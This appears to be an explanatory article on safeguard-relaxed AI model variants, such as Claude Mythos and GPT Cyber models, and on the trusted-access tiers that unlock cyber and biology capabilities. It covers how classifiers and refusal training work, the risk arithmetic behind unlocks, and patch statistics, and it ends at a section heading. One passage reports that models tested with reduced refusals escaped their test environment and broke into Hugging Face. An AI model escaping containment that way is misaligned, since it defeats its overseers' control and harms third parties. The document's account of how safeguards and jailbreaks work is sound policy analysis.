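# Safeguard-relaxed AI model variants: who decides what to unlock, for whom, and how it is audited

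## What a safeguard-relaxed variant is

A safeguard-relaxed variant is a version of an AI model that answers requests the general-release version blocks. The developer offers it only to users it has approved. The general-release version is open to any customer and keeps its full safeguards, which are the trained refusals, filters and account monitoring that stop a model from giving dangerous help. The American companies Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models, have offered such variants since early 2026, mostly for cybersecurity and more recently for biology.

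Developers make relaxed variants because of dual use, meaning that the same knowledge or tool can serve both protective and harmful purposes. A security team may need a working attack to test a repair, and a criminal needs the same attack. It is often impossible to tell from the request which of them is asking. By August 2026 many defenders were running into high refusal rates across the leading models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). Developers responded by looking at the user as well as the request. An unlock is a decision to remove or loosen a stated safeguard for a stated user or group. A trusted-access programme is the procedure by which users apply for, receive and can lose access to a relaxed variant.

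### How a hosted model refuses

Anthropic's and OpenAI's models run on servers belonging to the developer or a cloud company. Customers use them over the internet without holding a copy, which lets the developer check both requests and answers. In describing its preparations for releasing GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI lists refusals trained into the model, classifiers around it, and detection of abuse after it happens.

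Refusal training changes a language model's weights, the very large set of numbers that make up the model. After the main training, the developer trains the model further on examples of requests and suitable responses until it tends to decline dangerous requests. This tendency is stored in the same weights as everything else the model has learned, so the developer can't simply switch it off and has to train the model again to change it.

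A classifier is a separate AI system that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as dangerous, without changing the model's weights. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes how the cybersecurity check works on Claude Opus 5. A probe reads the model's activations, the intermediate values it computes while processing a request. Anything the probe flags goes to a second model, which Anthropic trained to evaluate the input and the output. The check covers files, search results and connected tools as well as the user's words, so an attached document can trigger it.

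Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026. When the model's classifiers flag a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead, and the user receives a notice. According to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026), Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. With this fallback, a customer whose harmless question is flagged by mistake still gets an answer. Anthropic said at the launch that it had tuned the classifiers to be cautious and that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average.

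OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) provides the best evidence that trained refusals and classifiers work independently. Daybreak is the company's access programme for security work. On a set of advanced security requests, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 1.5% with its classifiers on and 2.0% with them off, while a copy that OpenAI had retrained to refuse less completed 95.0%. OpenAI ran this test itself and built it from requests at the dangerous end of the range, so it does not measure how much ordinary defensive work the classifiers had been blocking.

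### Ways to relax the safeguards

A developer can switch off the classifiers for one field. The clearest case is Anthropic's pair of models from June 2026. In April, Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview to a limited group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers through Project Glasswing, and said that general release of such capabilities would have to wait for stronger safeguards. On 9 June it launched Fable 5 for everyone and Claude Mythos 5 for the Glasswing partners. Anthropic describes the two as the same underlying model. Fable's classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a rival model on Claude's answers). Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity safeguards for the Glasswing partners.

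If the two variants share an underlying model, they should perform alike wherever no classifier intervenes, and Anthropic's published scores for the successor pair are consistent with that. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports 74.6% for Fable 5.2 and 75.3% for Mythos 5.2, and attributes the gap to tasks where Fable's safeguards intervened. Anthropic also relied on the shared model when it assessed Mythos 5 for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, and inferred that Fable 5 would be similar. Both the scores and the claim that the variants share a model come from Anthropic.

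OpenAI instead fine-tuned a copy of GPT-5.4, training the finished model further on narrower material, and announced the result as GPT-5.4-Cyber on 14 April 2026. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes the new model as less likely to refuse legitimate security work and as having new capabilities, including binary reverse engineering, the analysis of compiled software without its source code.

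A safeguard-relaxed copy is derived from the original model, but how closely it behaves like the original has varied between releases. When OpenAI previewed GPT-5.5-Cyber in May, it said that it had trained the copy mainly to be more permissive and did not expect it to beat GPT-5.5 on every security test. The full version followed in June, and Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark* reports that it scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, against 25.95% for GPT-5.5. That gap could reflect greater skill or just fewer refusals. OpenAI addressed this ambiguity for GPT-6 Cyber, released in November. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026) relays the company's statement that the copy outperformed GPT-6 Astra on most security tasks, including those that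 Astra attempted without refusing.

A fine-tuned copy is a relaxed variant because it derives from a general-release model and answers requests that model blocks, but "the same model with the safeguards off" is a poor description of it. Approval for Mythos 5 lets a user access skills that Fable 5 already has. With GPT-6 Cyber, an approved user gets both permission and a more skilled model, so test results for the parent model are no longer enough to establish how dangerous the copy is. OpenAI assesses its copies separately under its Preparedness Framework, its rules for dangerous capabilities.

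The remaining method is to exempt an account. The developer keeps the same model and name but applies looser checks to requests from approved customers. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 under a programme called Trusted Access for Cyber, and now does so under Daybreak Blue, the lower of Daybreak's two access tiers. (An access tier is a level of access with its own entry requirements, permitted work and remaining blocks.) Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* sets out three tiers for security work. On most business accounts, the customer's administrator assigns a tier to a workspace or a staff role, so two colleagues can send the same request to the same model and get different results.

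An exemption of this kind is technically close to what Anthropic did for the Glasswing partners, but it is less visible to outsiders. Mythos 5 has a name, a price and a launch date, while an exemption is a setting inside a customer's account. Announcements can make the two hard to tell apart. OpenAI's April 2026 post offered looser checks on existing models to all approved customers and GPT-5.4-Cyber only to the highest tiers, and the software developer Simon Willison (2026) called the post difficult to follow.

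### One request at three levels of access

OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) gives an example in which a user asks for a proof of concept for a publicly known vulnerability. A proof of concept is a small program that demonstrates a software flaw. Defenders use such programs to check that a fix works, but an attacker could use one against systems whose owners have not yet installed the fix.

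With the general-release GPT-5.5, a classifier may stop the exchange and point the user to the trusted-access programme. If it doesn't, the model declines and offers safer help, such as a tool that only checks which software version a system runs. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber writes the demonstration and a deliberately vulnerable practice server to run it on.

The user then asks for a test against a live system. At the intermediate level, the model declines and offers to help check systems the user owns, while GPT-5.5-Cyber prepares the test.

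OpenAI chose the example and shortened the answers, so the example illustrates the policy but does not measure how reliably the models follow it. In the request as printed, the user gives no evidence of owning the live system or having permission to test it, so the model could not tell from the wording whether the user was a hired tester or an intruder. OpenAI intends this level for authorised work and relies on stronger verification of the customer beforehand and monitoring afterwards.

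Relaxed access still comes with restrictions. OpenAI's safeguards still block credential theft and malware deployment at the intermediate level. Anthropic prohibits extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data in every tier, and it warns approved users that permitted work may still trigger refusals and classifier blocks.

### Where the definition stops

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards without the developer's permission. It may produce the same answer as a relaxed variant, but a developer that discovers the jailbreak will try to block it. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic ran an external bug bounty in which testers spent over 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, one that works across many kinds of request. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test, and Anthropic concedes that preventing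 them completely is probably impossible.

When a developer releases a model's weights openly, anyone can download them and train the refusals away on their own machine, and the developer can't stop them by closing an account. These models affect the marginal risk of every unlock, which is the harm the unlock adds beyond what the same person could do with other available tools. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, citing TechCrunch, reports that some security researchers already argue that the limits on Daybreak Blue leave them worse off than attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed.

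A staged release gives some users a model earlier than others, but it does not in itself relax the model's safeguards. The Next Web (2026) reported that GPT-6 Astra went to a limited set of organisations on 3 September 2026, with paying subscribers due to follow within days, and that this version refuses to write proof-of-concept attacks. A developer can also stage the release of a relaxed variant, as OpenAI did when it gave GPT-6 Cyber to selected customers first. Claude Mythos Preview is a borderline case because it had no general-release counterpart from April to June. During that period it was a restricted model but not yet half of a pair.

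Developers also turn safeguards off in internal tests to find out what their models can do. No customer gets access, so there is no unlock, but the practice has its own dangers. Business Standard's *OpenAI expands Daybreak with GPT-5.6-Cyber amid AI cyber breaches* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, which OpenAI was testing with reduced cyber refusals, escaped the test environment and broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

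In June Anthropic planned to give a small number of life scientists a version with the biology and chemistry safeguards removed and the cybersecurity safeguards still in place. The company called this version Fable 5 in one passage of its announcement and listed it under Mythos 5 in another, and the name Mythos alone does not show which safeguards are off. The definition covers this version only if "relaxed" always refers to a particular field. The version is relaxed for biology and fully guarded for cybersecurity, while a penetration tester in the Cyber Verification Program has the reverse, since Anthropic's biology safeguards apply in every tier of that programme.

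The comparison also has to stay within one model. Claude Opus 5 answers biology questions that Fable 5 hands to a weaker model, but nobody has unlocked anything, because Anthropic simply judges Opus 5 less dangerous in biology. The same holds when a developer narrows a classifier for all customers. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1 in early testing and says the safeguards are as robust as before.

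The phrase "approved users" does not quite fit Claude Security, a tool that scans code for vulnerabilities and tracks repairs. Claude Enterprise customers outside the verification programme can currently use Mythos 5.2 through it. Anthropic limits the task they can use the model for but does not vet them for the programme.

### Models and variants in December 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI have both replaced their relaxed variants every few months. Anthropic had to suspend Mythos 5 temporarily in June, and followed it with Mythos 5.1 in September and Mythos 5.2 in November. OpenAI went from GPT-5.4-Cyber in April to GPT-6 Cyber in November, with two versions in between.

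| Developer | General-release variant | Relaxed access | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Same underlying model, safeguards lifted by field |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | The same models in the Cyber Verification Program | Account exemption, in three tiers |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | The same model in Daybreak Blue | Account exemption from system-level classifiers |
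| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6-Cyber in Daybreak Red | Fine-tuned copy |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber in Daybreak Red | Fine-tuned copy |

Life scientists apply for Mythos 5.2 through a separate Life Sciences Verification Program. Since 30 November, verified security teams in the US public sector have also been able to use Anthropic's three newest models in a government section of Amazon's cloud, according to Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026). CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reported that on 5 November OpenAI opened GPT-5.6-Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers and promised them GPT-6 Cyber over the following weeks. Google has a similar arrangement for its Gemini 3.8 Flash model, according to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra*.

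### Permission as the remaining barrier

In each of these pairs, the developer has already built the capability, and Fable 5's developer also runs it for the general public behind a filter. In Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026), Chris Boehm of the security company Zero Networks said that getting the capability to customers at scale without recklessness had always been harder than building it. In Infosecurity Magazine's *New Fable 5 Is a "Mythos-Class" LLM Available to All, Anthropic Announces*, Andrew Rubin, head of the security company Illumio, warned that limits at the interface leave the capability in place and that attackers will go after it directly.

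Extending Mythos 5.2 to one more organisation requires no new research or training. Once Anthropic approves a customer that connects through its developer console, an administrator at that customer turns on access with a switch on a settings page. Unless users jailbreak the model or steal its weights, they need someone's permission to get the capability.

For some other dual-use goods, that permission is a licence, which a public authority grants with conditions to allow an activity that the law otherwise forbids. For safeguard-relaxed models, the company that sells the model usually decides, although Anthropic reviews applications for its highest security tier together with the US government. OpenAI says it wants to avoid arbitrary choices by using objective criteria such as know-your-customer checks, a practice taken from banking in which a company verifies who a customer is before supplying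 a service. Someone still has to choose and apply the criteria. An audit checks whether they did so properly, with someone who did not make the decisions, systems or records examining them against a stated standard.

Auditing how customers used their access requires records, but some customers have zero data retention, which means the developer keeps no record of their requests or the model's answers. OpenAI warned in April that it might limit zero data retention for its more permissive models. Anthropic's security programme requires retention by default, but customers who already have an exemption can keep it for internal use.

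## Deciding which capabilities to unlock

A developer has to decide what approval will permit before it can decide whom to approve. The clearest way is to consider one capability for one group at a time, such as exploit writing for penetration testers, because the same capability can be much more useful to one group than to another. The developer then weighs the protective benefit, which is the harm the group prevents by using the capability, against the marginal risk of giving the group access.

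### Benefit against marginal risk

Suppose that each approved security team produces 1 unit of protective benefit a year. Each team also has a 0.1% chance per year that its access will be misused, perhaps because an employee turns criminal or an intruder steals a password. The expected yearly harm per team is then 0.001 times the harm of one misuse, so the unlock is worthwhile only if a misuse does less than 1,000 units of harm.

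Now suppose that whoever misuses the access could have done 60% of the harm with other tools. The unlock adds only the remaining 40%, and the break-even point rises to 1 ÷ (0.001 × 0.4), or 2,500 units. In general:

break-even harm = b ÷ (p × (1 − s))

Here b is the yearly benefit per team, p is the yearly chance of misuse, and s is the share of the harm that other tools would allow anyway. If s is 90%, the break-even point rises to 10,000 units.

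Defenders have other tools too. If those tools would give the team 60% of the benefit, the unlock adds only 0.4 units and the break-even point falls back to 1,000. A developer will unlock too much if it subtracts the harm that other tools already make possible but doesn't subtract the benefit they already provide.

Adding teams to the programme does not change the break-even point, but it makes a misuse more likely. With 1,000 such teams, the developer can expect an average of one misuse a year. If the teams' risks are independent, the chance of at least one misuse in a given year is about 63%.

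### What the sum leaves out

An average can hide extreme harms. Suppose that 999 of every 1,000 misuses do 100 units of harm each and the remaining one does 2 million. The average is about 2,100 units, which is below 2,500, so the unlock passes. But the 60% discount probably does not apply to the worst case, because ordinary tools are least likely to enable an attack on that scale. If no other tool could produce it, an average misuse adds about 2,040 units of harm, more than twice what the benefit can cover, and the unlock fails because of an event that the developer may never have observed.

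The 0.1% chance of misuse is also uncertain. If it is 1%, the first break-even point falls from 1,000 units to 100. A developer would need about 3,000 team-years without any misuse to be 95% confident that the rate is below 0.1%, which would take a programme of 100 teams 30 years. This assumes that the developer detects every misuse.

The sum also adds benefits and harms together as if the same people received both. A software company that repairs its own code gets most of the benefit, while the victim of a misuse might be a hospital with no connection to the programme. Someone who thinks a company's gain can't make up for a patient's death will want a separate limit on harm to outsiders, whatever the total, and the sum can't show whether they are right.

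### A head start for defenders

In June 2025, AI policy researchers proposed differential access, a strategy in which a developer shapes access to powerful cyber capabilities so that defenders gain more from them than attackers do. They objected that developers decided what to release by looking at harmful uses, without asking whether important defenders could use the capability safely. They also warned that refusing everyone could create an "offensive overhang", in which attackers steal, build or download a model and defenders who have had nothing comparable are unprepared.

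The developer first rates the model's skill from 0 (none) to 6 (that of a well-resourced state). It bases its decision on the highest score in any area, so it treats a model that scores 2 at one kind of task and 5 at another as a 5. It then sets a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source libraries, and looks for defenders who could achieve it. It judges them on maturity (their ability to use the capability securely) and criticality (how much depends on them).

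Depending on the result, the developer chooses one of three approaches or blends them:

- **Promote Access** suits lower-risk capabilities. The developer makes them widely available, possibly as open weights, and may pay or help important defenders to adopt them.
- **Manage Access** sorts users into tiers. In the researchers' illustration, makers of major operating systems get nearly unrestricted use. Smaller security vendors and independent researchers can write a proof of concept but cannot plan a campaign against a named target. Everyone else gets the ordinary safeguards.
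- **Deny by Default** limits the most dangerous capabilities to a very few defenders. At the extreme, a government could hold the model itself and run simulated attacks for other organisations as a service, so that they learn their weaknesses without touching the model.

The cybersecurity programmes of 2026 mostly fall under Manage Access, but Anthropic still lets any customer use its general models to review code, patch known problems and look for vulnerabilities in source code they own.

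One objection is that the strategy favours organisations that are already strong. Water utilities, schools and hospitals are often targeted, have small security budgets and score poorly on maturity. The researchers acknowledge this and suggest prioritising software suppliers and security firms, whose work protects many others. Anthropic has since tried to help more directly. Its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) announced a $35 million fund to secure open-source software. In October, Anthropic (2026) launched a programme that sends engineers as well as models to the defenders of power grids, water systems and transport networks.

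A second difficulty is that the researchers use a model's skill as a stand-in for risk, which also depends on attackers' resources, the cost of using the tool and the damage an attack could do. They chose skill because it is easier to measure, and they warn that outsiders can raise it cheaply after release by fine-tuning a model or connecting it to other software. Approved defenders also become attractive targets, because an intruder who takes over their accounts gets the capability too.

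Because of dual use, developers also can't simply unlock the defensive half of a skill. The researchers paired offensive capabilities with defensive ones and found heavy overlap. A developer can separate analysing malware from deploying it, for example, but for many other tasks it has to rely on knowing who is asking.

### What Anthropic's tiers unlock

Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) says the safeguards on the company's general models "block most cyber work" and describes a programme that loosens them in steps. Defense Access covers incident response, malware analysis and checking vulnerabilities. Red Team Access adds authorised penetration testing and writing exploits. Specialized Access adds authorised testing of critical systems, such as power grids and flight operating systems.

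Anthropic tested the steps on Claude Opus 5.5 with CyScenarioBench, which measures whether a model can plan and carry out a cyber operation with several stages. The benchmark has 10 challenges, and the model attempted each one five times at each level of access. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* gives these results:

| Access | Trials that met a block | Trials that succeeded |
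|---|---|---|
| No programme access | 50 of 50, all at the first prompt | 0 |
| Defense Access | 46 of 50 | 4 |
| Red Team Access | 0 of 50 | 34 |

The model succeeded 67.6% of the time with no safeguards, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026). That percentage is not a whole number of successes out of 50, so Anthropic must have used a different number of trials for it. ETV Bharat equates the figure with Specialized Access, but users in that tier still face prohibitions, even though it has the fewest blocks.

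The test is good evidence that the tiers differ. It also supports the design of Defense Access, because the safeguards interrupted most attempts at a multistage attack, which that tier does not permit. Under Red Team Access, the success rate was 68%, practically the same as without safeguards, so protection against this kind of operation has to come from vetting customers and monitoring what they do. Anthropic said, in ETV Bharat and elsewhere, that the results gave it confidence in sharing advanced skills more widely. For Red Team Access, that confidence has to rest on the vetting, which the benchmark did not test.

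Fifty trials also leave a wide margin of error. If they were independent, the true success rate could plausibly be between about 54% and 79% under Red Team Access, and between about 3% and 19% under Defense Access. Five attempts at the same challenge are not independent, so the real uncertainty is greater. A count of blocked trials doesn't show how far the model got before the block, and an attacker might find a partly completed operation useful.

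The test does not cover several questions that matter to the unlock. The reported results include no ordinary defensive tasks, so they do not show how often the safeguards stop a customer from doing permitted work. They also do not show how the tiers would perform against someone attempting a jailbreak. Help Net Security reports that Red Team Access keeps real-time blocks on deploying ransomware and on testing high-risk safety systems, but no trial at that level triggered a block, so the benchmark does not show whether those blocks work. The results are also one developer's measurement of its own product, and an outside tester could repeat the exercise with different challenges and a hostile user.

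In every tier, Anthropic forbids extortion, election interference, mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working), physical damage, and any request with stated malicious intent. Most of these uses have little or no protective benefit to weigh against their harm. Denial of service is less clear, because a company may want to flood its own website with traffic to see how much it can handle. A complete ban could still make sense if ordinary testing tools can already do this. The ban on stated malicious intent will catch only people who admit their intent.

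### Biology

When Anthropic launched Fable 5 in June 2026, it applied the fallback to most biology and chemistry requests. The safeguards on its earlier models had blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. Anthropic said it no longer trusted that approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research and because the models had become better at real scientific tasks. It admitted that the new safeguards were too broad, but said it had accepted that drawback in order to release the model safely and soon.

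Its main example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which researchers use to carry gene therapies into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell. Dyno Therapeutics supplied unpublished candidates, so the models had probably not seen the answers in training. Anthropic had not trained its Mythos-class models for the task, but they outperformed specialised protein models.

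This result is evidence of a skill that is useful for gene therapy, and Anthropic argues that the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. But predicting shell assembly is far from designing such a virus. Anthropic describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, and a correct prediction does not give anyone a working virus. The result justifies caution about one class of questions, but it is weak evidence that most biology questions need the same caution.

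Since then, life scientists have gained their own route to Mythos 5.2. Ordinary users may have benefited because Fable 5.2 blocks fewer requests than Fable 5.1, but Anthropic gives only a single figure for the drop, which does not show how much the biology safeguards narrowed.

*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) draws the line more precisely by dividing biological questions into three sets and matching each to a level of access. Catastrophe Avoidance covers the narrowest and most dangerous topics, such as evading the checks that DNA suppliers run on orders. Models should refuse to answer general users' questions on these topics, and even biosecurity specialists would need extra vetting. Biomedical DURC (dual-use research of concern) covers subjects such as general methods of virus engineering, which a model could discuss with verified scientists. Related Biology contains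 harmless questions and questions that come close to the boundary without crossing it, and a model should always answer them.

Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the benchmark's 542 prompts, and each prompt had to win consensus approval in three rounds of review. The most dangerous set has 249 prompts, the middle set has 149 and the harmless set has 144. The prompts vary in tone, length and directness so that a model cannot do well just by reacting to frightening words. A developer could use the middle set to check that an unlock for scientists has taken effect, and the dangerous set to check that it has not unlocked too much. Because the benchmark tests answers to direct questions, it would miss a dangerous project that a user had split into many innocent steps.

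The risk an answer adds also depends on what the user can do with it. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) reviewed the evidence in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* and found that AI helps more with digital tasks than with physical laboratory work. In one randomised study of 153 people, access to mid-2025 models did not significantly improve novices' completion of laboratory tasks related to making viruses. In another study, on computer-based tasks, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. A later analysis disputes the reassuring interpretation of this evidence, arguing that researchers have exaggerated the need for hands-on skill.

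This matters for biology programmes because the people they select have already overcome the physical barrier, since an approved laboratory has equipment, materials and trained staff. Chan and colleagues suggest that users with some biological training may gain more from a model than novices do, and they treat insiders as a distinct risk because insiders can get around verification and monitoring. An unlock benefits such a laboratory most, but it is also where a single dishonest member could do the most harm. A study of novices is therefore a poor basis for estimating the marginal risk of a programme for scientists.

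### From finding a flaw to repairing it

One argument for unlocking cybersecurity capabilities before biology is that once defenders know about a security flaw, they can fix it and permanently stop attackers from using it. Nobody can patch the human body in the same way. The argument is sound in principle, but its strength depends on how many of the discovered flaws get fixed.

That question cannot be answered from Project Glasswing's largest figures, because they count discoveries. Help Net Security reports that the partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026 and that Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found another 5,500 between April and October. More than 33,000 of the total were rated critical or high severity. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* adds that Anthropic expects the true impact to be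 at least five times higher. ETV Bharat explains that the counts come from 33 reports by organisations that classified their findings differently, and that fewer than half of the organisations disclosed how many flaws they had patched.

Companies have often repaired their own code quickly. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Claude Security customers used Opus 4.7, which is generally available, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic attributes that speed largely to companies fixing their own software, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

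The open-source record is much weaker. By 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 vulnerabilities to the maintainers of open-source projects and knew of 97 patches, according to figures from its public dashboard preserved in Openwall (2026). By 2 November, it had reported 5,087 and knew of 629 patches (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known patch had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to almost 4,500.

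In May, Anthropic gave three explanations for the low number of patches: most reports were still within the 90 days that maintainers normally get before publication, some repairs appear without any announcement, and maintainers had more work than they could handle. The first explanation is now much weaker. Even if all 629 patches fixed flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only 39% of those flaws more than five months later. This comparison is slightly unfair to the maintainers because the May total may include duplicates. Anthropic removed many duplicates from its November figures, according to its *About this dashboard* (2026).

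*Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports an even lower count of fixes, by Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck. He identified 5,276 valid and distinct vulnerabilities in Anthropic's public ledger of findings, of which 217 were marked as fixed. Between September and November, Anthropic added 4,613 entries, and the number marked as fixed grew by 15. The 217 is hard to reconcile with the dashboard's 629, but both are small compared with the number of findings.

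Maintainers' experiences differ sharply. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer tool cURL, analysed 34 of the 45 reports he received. Of those, he found that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low in severity. The maintainer of radare2, a tool for analysing compiled programs, received 372 reports and could find no false positives. *Myths in R2Land* (pancake, 2026) calls the reports impressive but explains that one person maintains the project as a hobby. According to pancake, Mozilla's 271 Firefox repairs took more than 100 developers about two months.

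So even accurate findings can overwhelm the people who have to act on them. Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly. *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes* (Wolf and Cochran, 2026) describes a pilot in which GitHub and Microsoft filtered thousands of raw AI findings down to 99 checked, private reports for six open-source projects.

A patch also protects only the people who install it. *AI makes finding open source flaws easier* (Kumari, 2026) describes a report by IBM and Red Hat that cites two studies of repair times. In one, organisations took an average of about 55 days to fix serious flaws in applications and their interfaces. In the other, half of the flaws in components from outside suppliers were still present after 358 days. IBM and Red Hat sell services in this area, but it is uncontroversial that every organisation that uses a component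 has to find it, test the new version and install it.

The delay is dangerous because somebody else may find the same flaw. VulnCheck identified 18 findings that were patched before Anthropic reported them. In those cases the other discoverer seems to have been friendly, but an attacker would not have told the maintainer.

The claim that cybersecurity capabilities can be unlocked first therefore holds for organisations that own their code and can update it quickly. It is a stronger reason to unlock finding and checking flaws than to unlock multistage attacks, which may show how serious a flaw is but do not repair it. For software that volunteers maintain, the benefit depends on extra help with repairs, and a developer that counts every finding as a benefit will overstate the case for unlocking. After six months of Glasswing, Anthropic acknowledged that it had not yet achieved "a sufficient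 reduction in cyber risk".

Biology also has a protection that cybersecurity lacks. Someone with a working exploit can launch it immediately, while someone with a dangerous biological design still has to obtain materials and make it work. In an interview published by RAND, the biosecurity researcher Steph Guerra describes several places to intervene, including checks on DNA orders, early detection and tracing an attack to its source. The main arguments for moving more slowly in biology are the size of the worst outcome and the lack of a quick remedy.

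### The cost of blocking honest users

A false positive occurs when a safeguard blocks a harmless request. In the sum at the start of this section, each one counts as lost protective benefit. False positives can greatly outnumber correct blocks when few users are malicious. Suppose, in another hypothetical case, that 10 of 10,000 security requests come from criminals. A classifier that catches 9 of them and wrongly flags 10% of the other 9,990 will block 999 honest requests along with the 9 dangerous ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm each dangerous request would have done.

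Making a model stricter tends to make it block more harmless requests as well as more harmful ones. Marshall and colleagues cite a comparison of 32 language models in which those that blocked more toxic prompts also rejected more harmless ones. They also cite work in which further training reduced wrongful refusals without weakening safety, so the trade-off isn't fixed. A biologist who needs Fable 5's full ability still loses something with each wrongful block, even with the fallback.

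A trusted-access programme spares approved users many of these mistakes, but the broad safeguard still applies to everyone else, such as a student learning to defend networks or a small project whose maintainer never applies. This is the strongest reason not to treat such programmes as a substitute for better classifiers.

### When open-weight models catch up

The share of harm that other tools would allow, s in the formula, changes whenever someone releases a new model. Guerra's team at RAND evaluated several open-weight models and found their capabilities "quite comparable" to those of the leading hosted models. Removing their safeguards was cheap and easy. She adds that information is only one small step towards a biological attack, so a high s for answers to questions does not mean the attack itself would have happened anyway.

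Cybersecurity skills have also spread quickly between companies. By May 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute had found OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about level with Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had released to its partners in April. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* gives average scores on expert tasks of 71.4% for GPT-5.5 and 68.6% for Mythos Preview, a difference within the margin of error. In a simulated attack on a company network with no active defences, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3 of 10. The institute regards such skills as a by-product of general progress in programming and autonomy, which suggests that other developers will reach them without trying to. In August, *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* (Johnson, 2026) reported that cheaper models are improving too.

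In TechRadar's *Navigating the 'new normal'*, the founder of the security company Intruder calls restrictions "not a practical safeguard". An automated system that one of the company's researchers built on generally available models had found and exploited a previously unknown flaw in WordPress software. This shows that ordinary models can do some of this work when an expert directs them, but not that they could do all of it or do it for a beginner. Intruder also sells protection against the threat its founder describes.

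A rival's hosted model is also a weaker substitute than an open-weight one. GPT-5.5 had its own safeguards, so a criminal could not simply switch to it when Claude refused. If each developer counts its rivals' relaxed variants as freely available tools, every unlock will appear to justify the next, even though criminals still can't get approval to use any of those variants. In biology, Marshall and colleagues argue for a common minimum set of restrictions, because when developers restrict different information, someone can collect a forbidden answer piece by piece from several models.

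Open-weight models lower the marginal risk of an unlock, but they also limit how long it is valuable. Approved defenders have a head start only until an equivalent open model appears, and its value depends on how long it lasts compared with the time repairs take. Kumari reports that half of the flaws in outside components remain after 358 days. Assuming a steady rate of repair, about 84% of these flaws would still be open after a three-month head start, 70% after six months and 49% after a year. These periods are hypothetical, but the calculation suggests that speeding up repairs could matter as much to defenders as receiving the model early.

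## Deciding which users qualify

OpenAI and Anthropic call the people they approve "trusted" or "verified" defenders, but these terms don't distinguish between an applicant's identity, competence, authorisation and intent. An applicant who meets the standard on three of these can still be dangerous.

### Four questions about an applicant

| Question | Evidence a developer can ask for | What remains unknown |
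|---|---|---|
| Who is the applicant? | Passport, live photograph, business registration | What a person with genuine papers plans to do |
| Are they competent? | Professional certificates, credited discoveries, past test reports | What they will use the skill for |
| Are they authorised to work on the target? | A contract or written permission from the system's owner | Whether the permission covers the next target |
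| What do they intend? | A statement of planned use, a record of past conduct | Plans that they hide or form later |

A developer can check a user's identity once, because it rarely changes, but authorisation applies only to a particular job. A security tester with permission to attack a bank's website may have none to touch its supplier's. When a developer approves an account for months of work, the applicant can't yet show permission for tests that haven't been arranged, so the developer has to rely on a promise to obtain it.

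Skill can help a dishonest user do harm as well as help an honest one do useful work. *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedures for Model Access Decisions* (2024) notes that groups of users differ in their goals, resources, time and skill at drawing capabilities out of a model, and recommends that developers assess what each group could do with each kind of access. Under that approach, a certificate that proves skill would not count only in the applicant's favour.

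In May 2026, OpenAI said that wider access would require more confidence about who is using the model, which systems they are targeting and whether the work is authorised. OpenAI did not list intent, but its rules for approved users forbid dual-use work done with malicious intent.

### Selection by invitation

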